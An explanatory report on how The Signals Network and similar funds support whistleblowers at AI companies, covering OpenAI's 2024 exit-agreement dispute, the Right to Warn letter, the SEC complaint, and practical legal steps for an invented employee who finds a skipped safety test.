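# The Signals Network's support for whistleblowers at AI companies

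## The Signals Network and the OpenAI disputes of 2024

The Signals Network (TSN) is a small nonprofit in San Francisco that supports whistleblowers, people who disclose wrongdoing or danger in the public interest, usually after learning of it at work. Depending on the case, it offers legal help, counselling, temporary safe housing, online security, career support or direct financial aid. Its best-known cases come from companies such as Uber and Facebook. In 2024 it also began to speak about the staff of AI developers, in the same months that a dispute broke out over the papers OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Most public information about TSN comes from TSN itself, and very little of it concerns AI cases.

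### A service for journalists' sources

Gilles Raymond, a French entrepreneur, founded TSN in 2017 with journalists, lawyers and whistleblowers. He put in around $300,000 after selling his news business, News Republic, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's article *A New Collaboration Sets a Higher Bar for Working with Whistleblowers*. TSN's executive director, Delphine Halgand-Mishra, was previously US director of Reporters Without Borders.

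They set out to solve a newsroom problem. Holger Stark, who ran investigations at the German weekly Die Zeit, told GIJN that at least three times a major story had collapsed when a potential source backed out, because he and his colleagues could not guarantee the person legal, physical or psychological protection. In TSN's first project, in 2018, five news organisations put out a joint call for sources on the misuse of data and gave anyone who asked a list of pro bono (unpaid) lawyers that TSN had drawn up. TSN kept out of the reporting. Once the stories ran, the journalists stepped back and TSN took on the source's legal, emotional and publicity needs. Halgand-Mishra said TSN deliberately waited until then because the source's relationship with the journalist and the lawyer was privileged, and TSN did not want to be "a potential weakness in any legal case".

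Reflecting that history, TSN still described the people it supports in April 2024 as a selected group who had contributed to published reports of significant wrongdoing. That description doesn't easily fit an engineer who is worried about a model but has told nobody.

A few cases gave TSN its standing in the technology industry. Mark MacGann gave The Guardian more than 124,000 internal Uber documents, according to The Signals Network's *TSN hosts IRE panel with Knight Foundation*, and TSN represented him in 2022. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook content in Kenya, told his story to the Time reporter Billy Perrigo. TSN gave Motaung independent legal advice and, after publication, psychological support, according to Perrigo in *How to Prepare for the AI Whistleblowers*. TSN also represented Anika Collier Navaroli, formerly of Twitter, who testified to the congressional committee on the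 January 6th attack, according to the encyclopedia entry *The Signals Network*.

By the spring of 2024 TSN expected the next such person to come from AI. Its article *TSN discusses how journalists can prepare for A.I. whistleblowers* describes a panel it held on the subject on 19 April at a journalism festival in Perugia, Italy. Halgand-Mishra said she was certain that news of what goes on in AI companies would come "from insiders", meaning current or former staff. But Jennifer Gibson, TSN's legal director, said tech workers were already speaking out less than they had a few years before, partly because they feared surveillance by their employers, and that AI would make that worse. A couple of weeks later, Perrigo noted that no big whistleblower had yet come out of a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable AI models. One came forward by the middle of May, though he brought no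 leaked documents.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked for two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mostly on forecasting. In April 2024 he announced on the forum LessWrong that he had resigned because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. He did not mention his exit papers then, but in a comment on the forum on 11 May he confirmed that he had refused to sign them, giving up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Press estimates valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. The dates and figures are in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that directs AI insiders to sources of support.

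On 17 May, Kelsey Piper of Vox described the document. It combined a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids a person to reveal specified information, with a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a person to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. According to the passage of Piper's report that Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, the ban on criticism lasts for life, and a former employee breaks the agreement merely by admitting that the NDA exists. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. The secrecy clause largely explains why outsiders had heard nothing, since people who signed could not mention the agreement, and almost everyone before Kokotajlo seems to have signed.

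OpenAI backed down within a day. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over an unsigned agreement. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have," in the text preserved by Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. According to AIWI, Vox then obtained company documents and reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known of the clawback terms and signed off on them. OpenAI repeated the promise on equity in a memo to former employees, and said it would release them from non-disparagement obligations unless these were mutual. It is hard to check how fully OpenAI did this. AIWI counts five people who have said publicly that OpenAI released them, while possibly more than 500 signed.

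After OpenAI's retreat in late May 2024, a former employee could probably call the company reckless without losing any shares, but backing the charge with an internal test result could still breach a confidentiality agreement. Kokotajlo had signed a separate confidentiality agreement when he joined, and he wrote that he was "still not completely free to speak". The company has kept this position since, and OpenAI (2026) states that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure.

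### The "Right to Warn" letter

After the Vox story, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, offered Kokotajlo his services for free. Kokotajlo passed Lessig's name on to others who felt as he did. By mid-June, Lessig had 15 former OpenAI employees as clients, he told Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site.

On 4 June thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, and four of those six still worked at OpenAI. Three of the field's best-known scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

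1. No agreement will forbid criticism of the company over risks, and the company will not punish such criticism by holding back equity or other vested benefits.
2. Current and former employees will have a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. Employees may raise risks openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
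4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last of these would require the most of a company, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that people should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily and should first try a proper anonymous channel once one exists. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go to the public.

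The signatories asked companies for promises because, they said, ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Most whistleblower statutes forbid retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit, against a person who reports a breach of the law. If no law covers a danger, a person who reports it may not be protected.

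Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, work through an example. A company trains a new model, and a routine safety evaluation finds that with a little manipulation the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases it with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and misdescribes the test results in public. Is that illegal? After a disaster a creative prosecutor might find a charge that sticks, but beforehand the answer is at best highly uncertain. Now suppose an employee quietly takes the test results to a government agency and the company fires them for it. Bullock and Arnold, writing in mid-2025, doubted that the employee would have any legal remedy, because California's general whistleblower statute, the most important one for staff at these companies,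 protected only reports of violations. (California has since added a law for frontier developers, and a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect reports of serious danger as such.)

Stephen Kohn, a veteran whistleblower attorney, argued days after the letter that the gap is narrower than this. He said that about 45 states, including California, recognise "public policy" exceptions that can cover a person who warns the authorities of a possible catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a law. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) reports his view. If Kohn is right, the employee in the example has a case, but they would find that out only by suing after losing the job. The exception he describes also concerns warnings to authorities, while the signatories wanted to be able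 to warn the public as well.

Journalists had a different complaint, that the letter contained almost no facts. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific allegation in that day's New York Times story, that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The newsletter predicted that the letter would reinforce the views of readers who already doubted AI risk. It called such letters opaque and said they offered little on what safe development would look like.

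The obvious reply, which Platformer also gave, is that the agreements forbade the signatories to say more. Kokotajlo made the same point on a New York Times podcast, calling it "tricky" to give details while his confidentiality obligations stood. Lessig thought his clients were free to criticise the company, but said they still feared legal liability if they spoke. This defence is fair but perhaps incomplete, because Kokotajlo also said on the podcast that the evidence of danger is public and nobody needs OpenAI's secrets to see it. If so, he could have set out more of that evidence.

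More details emerged in the press within weeks. On 12 July the Washington Post reported employees' accounts that OpenAI had rushed safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. Grassley (2024), a US senator from Iowa, raised the episode in a letter to Altman.

### The complaint to the SEC

Meanwhile, in June, one or more people from OpenAI had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. Their lawyer was Kohn, whose firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (KKC), specialises in whistleblower cases. On 1 July they sent the SEC's chairman a follow-up letter, which became public on 13 July, when The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reported on a copy from Grassley's office.

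The complaint fell within the remit of the SEC, which regulates financial markets, because it concerned OpenAI's contracts. Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, called the agreements "clear violations" of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 finance law under which the SEC protects and rewards people who report securities violations. His clients therefore did not have to show that any AI risk was illegal, only to allege that OpenAI had obstructed reports to a regulator. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists the alleged obstructions: the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and employees had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements secret, and waive the payments Congress created for whistleblowers. The complainants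 wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing an NDA, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell all past and present staff of their right to report.

The outcome is unknown. Kohn said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded, but the Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation, and AIWI's later account records no disclosed action. In his 1 August letter, Grassley asked OpenAI whether it had changed the agreements and how many employees had sought permission to talk to federal authorities.

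### What OpenAI changed, and when

AIWI's case study dates the publication of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy to April 2024 in one passage and October 2024 in another. OpenAI's own pages show that April 2024 is when the company introduced its Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports. The hotline therefore came before both the Vox story and the letter. The published *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) is marked as the October 2024 version. OpenAI issued a longer revision on 12 January 2026.

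The two versions treat unregulated risk differently. The 2024 examples of concerns an employee might raise covered AI safety only when it involved a violation of law, regulation or company policy. If an employee thought a launch was dangerous but saw no violation, OpenAI treated this as a disagreement about a business decision and referred it to the teams in charge of that decision. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers, third parties or society. The company forbids retaliation over such concerns and says staff may go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first.

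That meets part of what the signatories had asked for. The outside authorities on OpenAI's list are government bodies such as regulators, law enforcement and Congress. The policy acknowledges limited legal protection for public disclosure in the European Union, but elsewhere it makes no comparable provision for disclosure to journalists or nonprofits. AIWI also warns that the protection from retaliation may be a voluntary promise that an employee could not necessarily enforce in court.

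### TSN's part in the events

TSN was not counsel in either matter. Lessig represented Kokotajlo and other signatories, Kohn represented the people who went to the SEC, and no public account describes TSN as having a role in either group's case. TSN could have advised someone in confidence without outsiders knowing, but it usually says publicly when it represents a client. That same spring, for example, it was publicising its work for Joshua Farinella, a former manager of a shrimp factory in India, whom it had helped to file reports with the US Food and Drug Administration and other agencies.

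The Signals Network's May newsletter, *Celebrating the whistleblowers risking everything to make the world safer* (2024), led with Farinella's case. TSN had posted the same news on 20 May, three days after the Vox story, but the newsletter does not mention OpenAI's exit agreements. TSN also does not appear to have published any statement on the "Right to Warn" letter in May or June. Its posts from those months deal with Farinella, aviation safety and its conference panels.

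One of those panels, held on 22 June at the Investigative Reporters and Editors conference in Anaheim, California, was about AI. Halgand-Mishra moderated the session, titled "How can we prepare for AI whistleblowers?", with Erika Cheung, who had helped expose the blood-testing company Theranos, and Garance Burke, an investigative journalist at the Associated Press. The speakers discussed what motivates AI whistleblowers, what they risk and what protects them. TSN's published summary is a few sentences long and gives no specific advice. TSN had announced the session in May, before the letter came out, so it was not a response to the letter.

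TSN's first public comment on OpenAI seems to be in its July newsletter, *OpenAI whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC & our new Chief of Staff* (The Signals Network, 2024). Gibson called the news of the NDAs "awful, but not surprising" and argued that AI regulation "is doomed to fail unless it protects those working inside these companies". She described the agreements as illegal, as the complainants alleged, but the SEC has announced no finding. Her wider argument was close to what the insiders were asking for. William Saunders, who signed the letter, told a Senate hearing that September that insiders need "a clear point of contact, and legal protections" (Saunders, 2024).

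TSN's July newsletter linked to its *Tech Workers Guide to Whistleblowing*, an international series. TSN described the series as a starting point for making a plan and cautioned that the guides are no substitute for legal advice.

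## What The Signals Network advises before an employee speaks up

TSN has written three guides for people deciding whether to speak up. The oldest, The Signals Network's *The Tech Worker Handbook* (2021), is the legal part of a larger free handbook for US tech workers. Ifeoma Ozoma, who had spoken out about racism, sexism and unequal pay at Pinterest, coordinated the full handbook, and other contributors covered security and the media. TSN spent months interviewing whistleblowers and lawyers for its part, according to The Signals Network's *Launch of The Tech Worker Handbook*. UK and Irish editions followed in September 2023. According to The Signals Network's *TSN announces new tech whistleblowing guides for U.K., Ireland* (2023), these editions explain the risks and the law but do not encourage anyone to blow the whistle.

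None of the three has a chapter on AI companies, and TSN does not seem to have updated any of them for AI laws. The Tech Worker Handbook's home page calls the US handbook a "living document", but The Signals Network's *Legal*, the online introduction to TSN's part, still gives TSN's caseload "as of September 2021". The Signals Network's *A Tech Workers Guide to Whistleblowing UK Edition* mentions "AI-related ethical issues" as something a worker might report, but its chart of regulators includes no AI body. The chart also describes the Online Safety Bill as pending; the bill became law a month after the guide came out. The Signals Network's *Tech Whistleblowing Guides*, the current web page for the series, announces no AI edition.

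For someone at a frontier lab, the US guide's biggest gap is therefore its coverage of the law. It predates SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, and doesn't indicate which authority would want a report about a dangerous model. AIWI's *The AI insider's OpSec & Privacy Toolkit* offers this audience newer advice on security. Most of the guide's practical advice still applies, and an invented case shows how much it helps.

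### A skipped test

Ruth tests models for dangerous capabilities at a frontier lab in San Francisco. The company's release checklist requires a test of whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A week after a release, Ruth notices that someone has marked this test as complete, but the results folder is empty. Her manager says the team ran out of time. Ruth thinks the release was dangerous, but she cannot name a law the company broke.

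The Signals Network's US guide starts with a self-assessment of 51 questions. Several are about stamina and money, such as whether the employee has savings, whether her visa depends on the job, whether she could spend several years on this, and whether she could accept having no effect. The most important question at this point is whether what she saw is "objectively misconduct", and whether her job lets her see enough to know. She might not see enough if, for example, another team ran a relevant test and stored the results elsewhere.

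An employee could ask a colleague about the concern. The guide suggests neutral wording, such as "Am I misunderstanding this?", and talking away from the office and off company software. The colleague might quickly clear up the concern or confirm it, but might also tell management. The UK guide warns that such conversations can get a person labelled a troublemaker and make it harder for a regulator to hide their identity later. Asking one trusted colleague a careful question is probably worth the risk, but asking around the team is not.

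Suppose the colleague confirms that nobody ran the test. Ruth's next step in the guide is to ask whether the company broke a law, a regulation, a company policy or a duty to shareholders. So far she can only point to a company policy.

### Reading the NDA

Ruth signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined, and she may not know what it covers. The Signals Network reports that Business Insider reviewed 36 tech workers' agreements in 2021, and that more than two-thirds of the workers were unsure what theirs forbade them to say. She should also look for a non-disparagement clause, under which the company could sue her even over a true statement.

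The guide states firmly that an NDA cannot stop Ruth from talking to a lawyer about private company matters or reporting a violation of federal law to the government. It also says that NDAs are not binding on information "manifestly in the public interest". Ruth shouldn't rely on that claim, because the guide cites no statute for it and the specific protections it describes are for reports of violations to the authorities. The guide quotes Ozoma's point that companies don't need to win in court, because the prospect of having to hire a lawyer keeps most people quiet.

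Ruth would be better placed in London or Dublin. In the UK, a contract cannot prevent a "protected disclosure", meaning a report that meets the tests in the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. Irish law has the same rule and adds immunity from civil liability, according to The Signals Network's *A Tech Workers Guide to Whistleblowing Ireland Edition*. In both countries she is protected only if her report meets the legal tests, and she would learn that for certain only if the case reached a tribunal or court. Irish law presumes that the report meets them unless the employer proves otherwise.

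If Ruth resigns, the company may ask her to sign a second agreement. In the US guide, Ozoma advises against signing an exit NDA if the company offers nothing in return. If it does offer something, he suggests deciding whether the offer is worth it. This advice doesn't quite fit a case like OpenAI's in 2024, where the company threatened to take away shares that people had already earned.

### Evidence and devices

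Ruth's evidence is a checklist entry and an empty folder, both on company systems. She could copy them, photograph them, or take nothing and write down what she saw.

Copies of company documents would be the best proof, but taking them is also the easiest way to get fired. Mary Inman, a whistleblower lawyer quoted in the US guide, says workers may use documents they can access through their job but must not go on "fishing expeditions". One of her clients got into trouble for downloading a whole database. The guide also describes the case of Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI group. In early 2021 she ran a script to pull her own notes about alleged discrimination out of her work email. Google's security system flagged it, and the company suspended and then fired her, citing the removal of confidential documents. A frontier lab probably monitors its employees at least as closely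 to protect its models.

Photographs taken with a personal device are harder to detect. (The UK guide suggests screenshots in one place but warns in another that employers may notice them.) But a photograph of a confidential page is still a copy of it. According to Tech Worker Handbook's *Glossary*, the law will "generally" protect a worker who takes company information to report a violation of the law and gives it to the government or a lawyer. Ruth has no violation to report, so she can't count on this protection.

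Ruth's remaining option is to take notes. The UK guide stresses that a whistleblower is not an investigator and does not have to prove the case. She can write down where a file is and let a regulator, who often has the power to demand documents, obtain it. The company could change or delete the file first, leaving only her word, but this still looks like the best option until she has advice. She should note the date, the checklist entry, the location of the folder and what her manager said. She should be brief, because Inman says that notes are arguably protected if made at a lawyer's direction, but probably not if made in the ordinary course of a job.

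Ruth should not use her work laptop, phone or accounts for any of this. In *Security*, Matt Mitchell, who worked on the handbook's security guide, assumes that all companies track their workers. The US guide adds that if Ruth uses a company device, she could lose her attorney-client privilege, the rule that generally keeps confidential talks with a lawyer out of evidence. It recommends the encrypted services Signal and ProtonMail.

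### Employer, regulator or press

In the UK and Ireland, the conditions for legal protection get stricter as a report moves further from the employer. The table lists these conditions as TSN's two guides describe them.

| Who receives the report | UK | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The worker reasonably believes that the information shows one of six kinds of wrongdoing and that reporting it is in the public interest | The worker learned the information through work and reasonably believes it tends to show a listed wrongdoing |
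| Designated regulator | As above, and the worker reasonably believes that the matter is within the regulator's remit and that the information is substantially true | As above, with the same two extra conditions |
| Journalist | The information is substantially true, the worker is not seeking personal gain, and going to the press is reasonable. The worker must also fear victimisation, fear a cover-up where no designated regulator exists, have reported the matter already, or be revealing an exceptionally serious failure | The worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true. In addition, an earlier report led to no proper action in time, the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or going to a regulator would risk punishment or probably achieve little |

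Both countries count a danger to health and safety as wrongdoing, even if nobody has broken a law. The UK guide adds that this applies even if the harm has not happened yet or the worker turns out to be wrong. Skipping a test for biological weapons seems to fit, though the guide warns that poor practice alone may not be enough. Ruth's wording would matter too, because UK law protects information that someone could check, such as "the company released the model on this date without running this test", but not an allegation such as "the company ignores safety".

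The US has no single test like this. Ruth's protection there depends on which law covers her report, so being unable to name a law hurts her more in San Francisco than it would in London.

Telling her employer is the fastest way to get the test run and the least likely to breach her NDA. At a company with a policy like OpenAI's 2026 one, she would not need to allege a violation. The Signals Network advises going first to someone with the power to fix the problem, if she gets on with them, and framing her concern constructively. It considers central hotlines a weak way to change a company's practices, although a report on file may help her later. It also advises caution with company lawyers, because they work for the company.

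But reporting internally tells the company who is worried. The company could then hide the problem, force her out, or ask a court for an injunction to stop her from speaking. In the US guide, Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, another whistleblower support group, advises staying "under the radar" for as long as possible, which is hard to do if she reports internally first. In the UK, her tone is also a risk, because judges have accepted the dismissal of whistleblowers who raised their concerns too confrontationally.

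Among US regulators, the guide gives the most detail on the SEC, which accepts reports of false or misleading statements about a company. Ruth may have a case if the lab told investors that it runs this test before every release, but probably not if it told them nothing about it. The SEC usually keeps names confidential and can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. But rewards are rare, and according to the guide, cases usually take three to ten years. That may be too slow for Ruth, because people are already using the model she is worried about.

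In the UK she would have to choose among regulators with no obvious responsibility for AI models. The UK guide usefully suggests asking a regulator a hypothetical question anonymously before giving any details. She could also go to a member of Parliament, since the law lets MPs receive reports on any subject that a designated regulator covers. Ireland handles this more neatly. According to The Signals Network, a worker there who doesn't know where to go can report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who normally has 14 days to find the right body and must investigate if there is none.

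If Ruth goes to a journalist, press coverage could force the company to act within days, even if nobody has broken a law. But of her options, this one would give her the least protection in the US, because a story containing internal test records could breach her NDA. Tyler Shultz, another of the Theranos whistleblowers, says in the US guide that talking to a reporter "should not be your first step". If she does it anyway, she should agree with the reporter before saying anything on whether the story may name her, how it will describe her, when it will run, and whether the publication would fight a court demand for her identity. The reporter will eventually ask the company for comment, and she should ask to be warned before that happens.

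Leaving her name out may not protect her much, because only a few people could have known about the empty folder and the company would look at them first. Ozoma found that speaking openly protected her most, because any retaliation would also be public. Devine thinks that speaking openly and staying anonymous can both work, but that being half-anonymous is worse than either.

The UK guide also warns that the law treats a conversation with a charity like a disclosure to the press, unless the person speaks to a solicitor there. By that reasoning, someone in London who approaches TSN itself should ask for a lawyer before describing the problem.

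An internal report looks like Ruth's best first move if she trusts someone senior enough to act on it. But she can't take it back, and she doesn't yet know whether California law would protect her. The quickest place to ask that legal question is a chatbot.

### Keeping the details out of chatbots

In *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), TSN's executive director, Halgand-Mishra, advises whistleblowers against using these chatbots. Her first concern is that companies store the conversations. She cites a Stanford study of six large US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which found that all six use chat data to train their models by default. Courts have also begun to order companies to hand over conversations. For example, a federal court ordered OpenAI to produce user logs in a copyright lawsuit. A company fighting a whistleblower could ask for the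 same kind of record.

Dave Jochnowitz, who co-chairs the whistleblower practice at the law firm Outten & Golden, explains the danger to privilege in an interview with TSN's Sandrine Rastello. Privilege depends on confidentiality. If Ruth runs an email to her lawyer through a chatbot, she shares its contents with a third party and may lose the protection, Rastello reports in *Why Whistleblowers Should be Wary of AI*. In the worst case, she would have to give her employer everything she had typed into the chatbot, including her doubts about her own case. Jochnowitz is sceptical that switching off the training setting solves this.

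A recent court ruling had given Jochnowitz reason to worry. He tells Rastello that a Manhattan judge had ruled on the subject that month. He does not name the case, but it is almost certainly *United States v. Heppner*, in which the federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026. A defendant had used an AI service to write documents and then sent them to his attorneys. Rakoff held that the defendant could not claim privilege over the documents because the service was not confidential. *Better Call Claude* (McKay, 2026), a notice from the law firm Morvillo Abramowitz, uses the case to illustrate the confidentiality risks of asking AI for legal advice. The ruling means that passing Ruth's chats on to a lawyer afterwards might not protect them.

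The ruling is limited because it came from a single trial judge, whose decisions do not bind other courts, and it concerned a defendant, not a whistleblower. Given the reason Jochnowitz offers for it, a court might also rule differently on a service that does promise confidentiality. Halgand-Mishra acknowledges that "potentially safer platforms" are coming onto the market, but she names none and still considers an expert lawyer the best protection. If Ruth used such a platform, she would be risking her job on how a court would treat it.

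Halgand-Mishra acknowledges that several whistleblowers came to TSN in the months before the article because ChatGPT had recommended it, which complicates TSN's advice against using chatbots. She worries about how much they revealed to get that answer. Her headline tells whistleblowers to stop using chatbots altogether, but her evidence better supports her narrower advice not to share anything sensitive with them. Asking which organisations help tech whistleblowers, without naming an employer or describing an incident, reveals little, although it still leaves a record that someone asked. A search engine would answer the question about as well.

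AI insiders face a particular danger that neither Halgand-Mishra nor Jochnowitz mentions, because the company behind the chatbot may be their employer. This is a simple inference. If Ruth works at OpenAI and describes the skipped test to ChatGPT, the company she is worried about may store her account, so it would not need a court order to obtain it. How easily its staff could find or read the conversation would depend on internal rules she may not know. Using a rival company's chatbot would avoid this problem but not the others.

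### Finding and paying for a lawyer

All of Ruth's open questions are for a lawyer. The US guide advises choosing a lawyer who suits the type of wrongdoing, which is hard for someone who can't classify it. An employment lawyer could advise her on retaliation and her NDA. She might also need a lawyer who handles reports to the SEC, one who knows trade secrets, or, if she is considering the press, a First Amendment lawyer. The guide suggests asking each candidate about conflicts of interest and about their experience with similar cases, the company and its lawyers.

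Cost could be a bigger obstacle. Many US whistleblower lawyers work on contingency, taking a share of any money the client wins, typically 30% to 40%. According to the guide, a lawyer cannot do this if no payment is likely. Ruth still has her job, so she has no lost wages to claim, and she may have no case that qualifies for a reward. She would then have to pay by the hour, agree a flat fee, or find a lawyer willing to act for free. Contingency funding is therefore hardest to get for someone who comes forward early, before the company has punished anyone. In the UK, The Signals Network suggests checking union membership and home insurance for legal cover, and notes that some solicitors give a free half-hour.

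In the US too, Jochnowitz says, most whistleblower lawyers will assess a case for free, and he recommends sending it to 15 of them. According to the US guide, whatever an employee gives a lawyer stays confidential even if she never hires them. She could still begin with a few and leave out technical details the lawyers don't need. The guide recommends a short written summary of what happened, what she has done about it and what evidence she has.

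Jochnowitz would want Ruth to write her account herself. He told Rastello that more and more of his clients' messages come from AI tools and read alike, with claims of a high-stakes matter that will be "a real winner for your firm". He needs first-hand knowledge from a whistleblower. Ruth has some, and it fits on a page. She has not reported anything, copied any files or spoken to a reporter, so all three routes are still open to her. She decides to find a lawyer before choosing a route.

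## Asking for help: who qualifies, what is covered and how many are helped

Ruth can write to The Signals Network (TSN) before she has a lawyer, because TSN has its own lawyers and its help is free. She also seems to qualify. According to TSN's *How we support whistleblowers*, a whistleblower can be someone who "is thinking of disclosing" a threat or harm to the public interest that they know about through work. The threat does not have to be illegal. In 2024, TSN described its clients more narrowly, as people who had already contributed to published reports, and that wording still appears in its *Impact Report 2025*.

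### Making contact

Ruth can reach TSN from her own device, over Signal or ProtonMail. AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*, a guide for AI insiders, recommends that her first message include a short timeline, the kind of help she needs and her goal. She should not attach any documents.

Ruth could write in a few sentences that she works at an AI company which recently released a model without a safety test its own rules require, that she has discussed this with her manager and one colleague, and that she wants legal advice on whether and where to report it. She doesn't need to give her name, since TSN allows an anonymous first consultation. She can also leave out the company and the model for now, though a lawyer would eventually need the company's name to check for conflicts of interest. She should probably leave out what the test was for as well, because so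 few people know about the empty folder.

TSN becomes Ruth's lawyer only once it has notified her in writing and she has signed a retainer, the contract by which a client hires a lawyer. Before then, TSN promises not to share names or details without her consent. But it describes attorney-client privilege as covering "TSN clients seeking legal advice", and an ordinary promise of confidentiality may not withstand a court order. This difference probably matters little if she is talking to one of TSN's lawyers, whose duty of confidentiality does not depend on her hiring them. It could matter more if another member of staff answers, so Ruth should ask who she is talking to before she goes into detail.

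Financial help comes later still, because an applicant must have a lawyer before applying formally to TSN's Whistleblower Protection Fund. AIWI gives the application time as one to two days but doesn't specify whether that is how long the paperwork takes or how long TSN takes to decide. TSN warns that "no whistleblower can reasonably rely" on any of its services in advance, so Ruth should not resign on the assumption that the fund will pay her rent.

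### What the fund covers

According to AIWI, the fund can pay for:

- legal representation, court fees and tribunal costs
- living expenses and temporary relocation
- security and protection
- mental health support
- help with a career change
- help with publicity and the press

AIWI names only one exclusion, long-term living expenses, and says others vary by case. TSN may pay once or repeatedly, and it prefers to fund future costs, so Ruth should apply before she spends the money.

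TSN also considers an applicant's assets and other sources of funding, though AIWI gives no threshold. Those resources could count against frontier-lab staff, who are often well paid, even if much of their wealth is in shares they can't easily sell. They might get access to TSN's lawyers and contacts but little money.

### Two other funds for AI insiders

AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a comparison page last changed in November 2025, lists TSN alongside two newer organisations, LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) and Psst.org. All three offer free legal advice before a person has disclosed anything and allow an anonymous first consultation. They differ in what they fund and how they prefer to be contacted.

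| | LASST | Psst.org | TSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Safety of AI systems | Tech industry, with priority for AI and tech | Tech, AI, healthcare, environment, finance, public sector |
| Where | US legal issues only | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| Costs covered | Legal costs only, including technical experts who help the lawyers | Legal, living, security, mental health, career and publicity costs, but limited funding for outside lawyers | The same range, including outside lawyers |
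| Financial need | Whistleblowers don't have to prove it | Case by case | Case by case, taking assets into account |
| Timing | Usually pays after the expense | Can pay beforehand | Prefers to pay beforehand |
| First message | A very general outline | Details of the concern, through an encrypted form | Short timeline, help needed, goal |

Ruth's closest match is LASST, which the commercial litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024. She works in the US, her concern is about AI safety, and for now she needs only a lawyer. According to AIWI's *LASST*, the fund can pay for advice on going public or reporting to the authorities, for a defence against retaliation, and for the cost of answering a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence or testify. Journalists and relatives who support a whistleblower can also apply. If the lab fired Ruth and she needed help paying for rent or a therapist, she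 would have to apply to another organisation. If she worked in London under UK law, LASST could not fund her case.

Psst.org has more in common with TSN, where two of its co-founders used to work. Jennifer Gibson was TSN's legal director, and the page *The Signals Network* in the charity database Cause IQ lists Rebecca Petras as director of operations. Psst.org's most unusual service is the Safe, an encrypted store where workers can leave an account of what worries them. If two people at the same company leave similar accounts, Psst.org can connect them, and they can go to a journalist, a regulator or a member of Congress together. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reports that in August 2025 staff still matched accounts by hand while they developed an algorithm to do it.

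The Safe is meant for people who hold only part of the story, whom Gibson describes in GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* as having "important information, but not enough to risk everything". According to AIWI's *Psst.org*, only Psst.org's legal team can decrypt a request for a consultation. This may be why Psst.org invites details at the start. LASST instead tells people to leave out anything that might breach a duty of confidentiality to their employer.

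Matching only works if enough people use it. Psst.org received roughly 100 requests in its first year, 55 of them through a test version of the Safe, and Gibson told GIJN of at least one match. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. Ruth already has a colleague who can confirm her account, so waiting for a match would delay her while people go on using the model. Someone on another team who had noticed only a strange edit to the release checklist would have more to gain from a match.

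TSN is the best fit for a person who needs more than legal help or expects to be in the news. Psst.org funds nearly the same range of costs, but TSN has done this work since 2017 and has supported people such as Mark MacGann through heavy press coverage. An employee can also use more than one fund. In AIWI's example, LASST pays the legal costs while another organisation pays for therapy or living expenses.

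### One organisation or fifteen lawyers

AIWI recommends approaching one of these organisations first. Fewer people then know about the case, and if that organisation can't help or can pay only part of the cost, it can bring in another with the person's consent. If time is short, AIWI accepts contacting several at once, provided the person tells each organisation that others have been contacted.

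Dave Jochnowitz, by contrast, advised writing to 15 lawyers. He told Rastello that several will look at a decent claim and several will call back about a good one, but that lawyers will reply that a weak claim has no merit.

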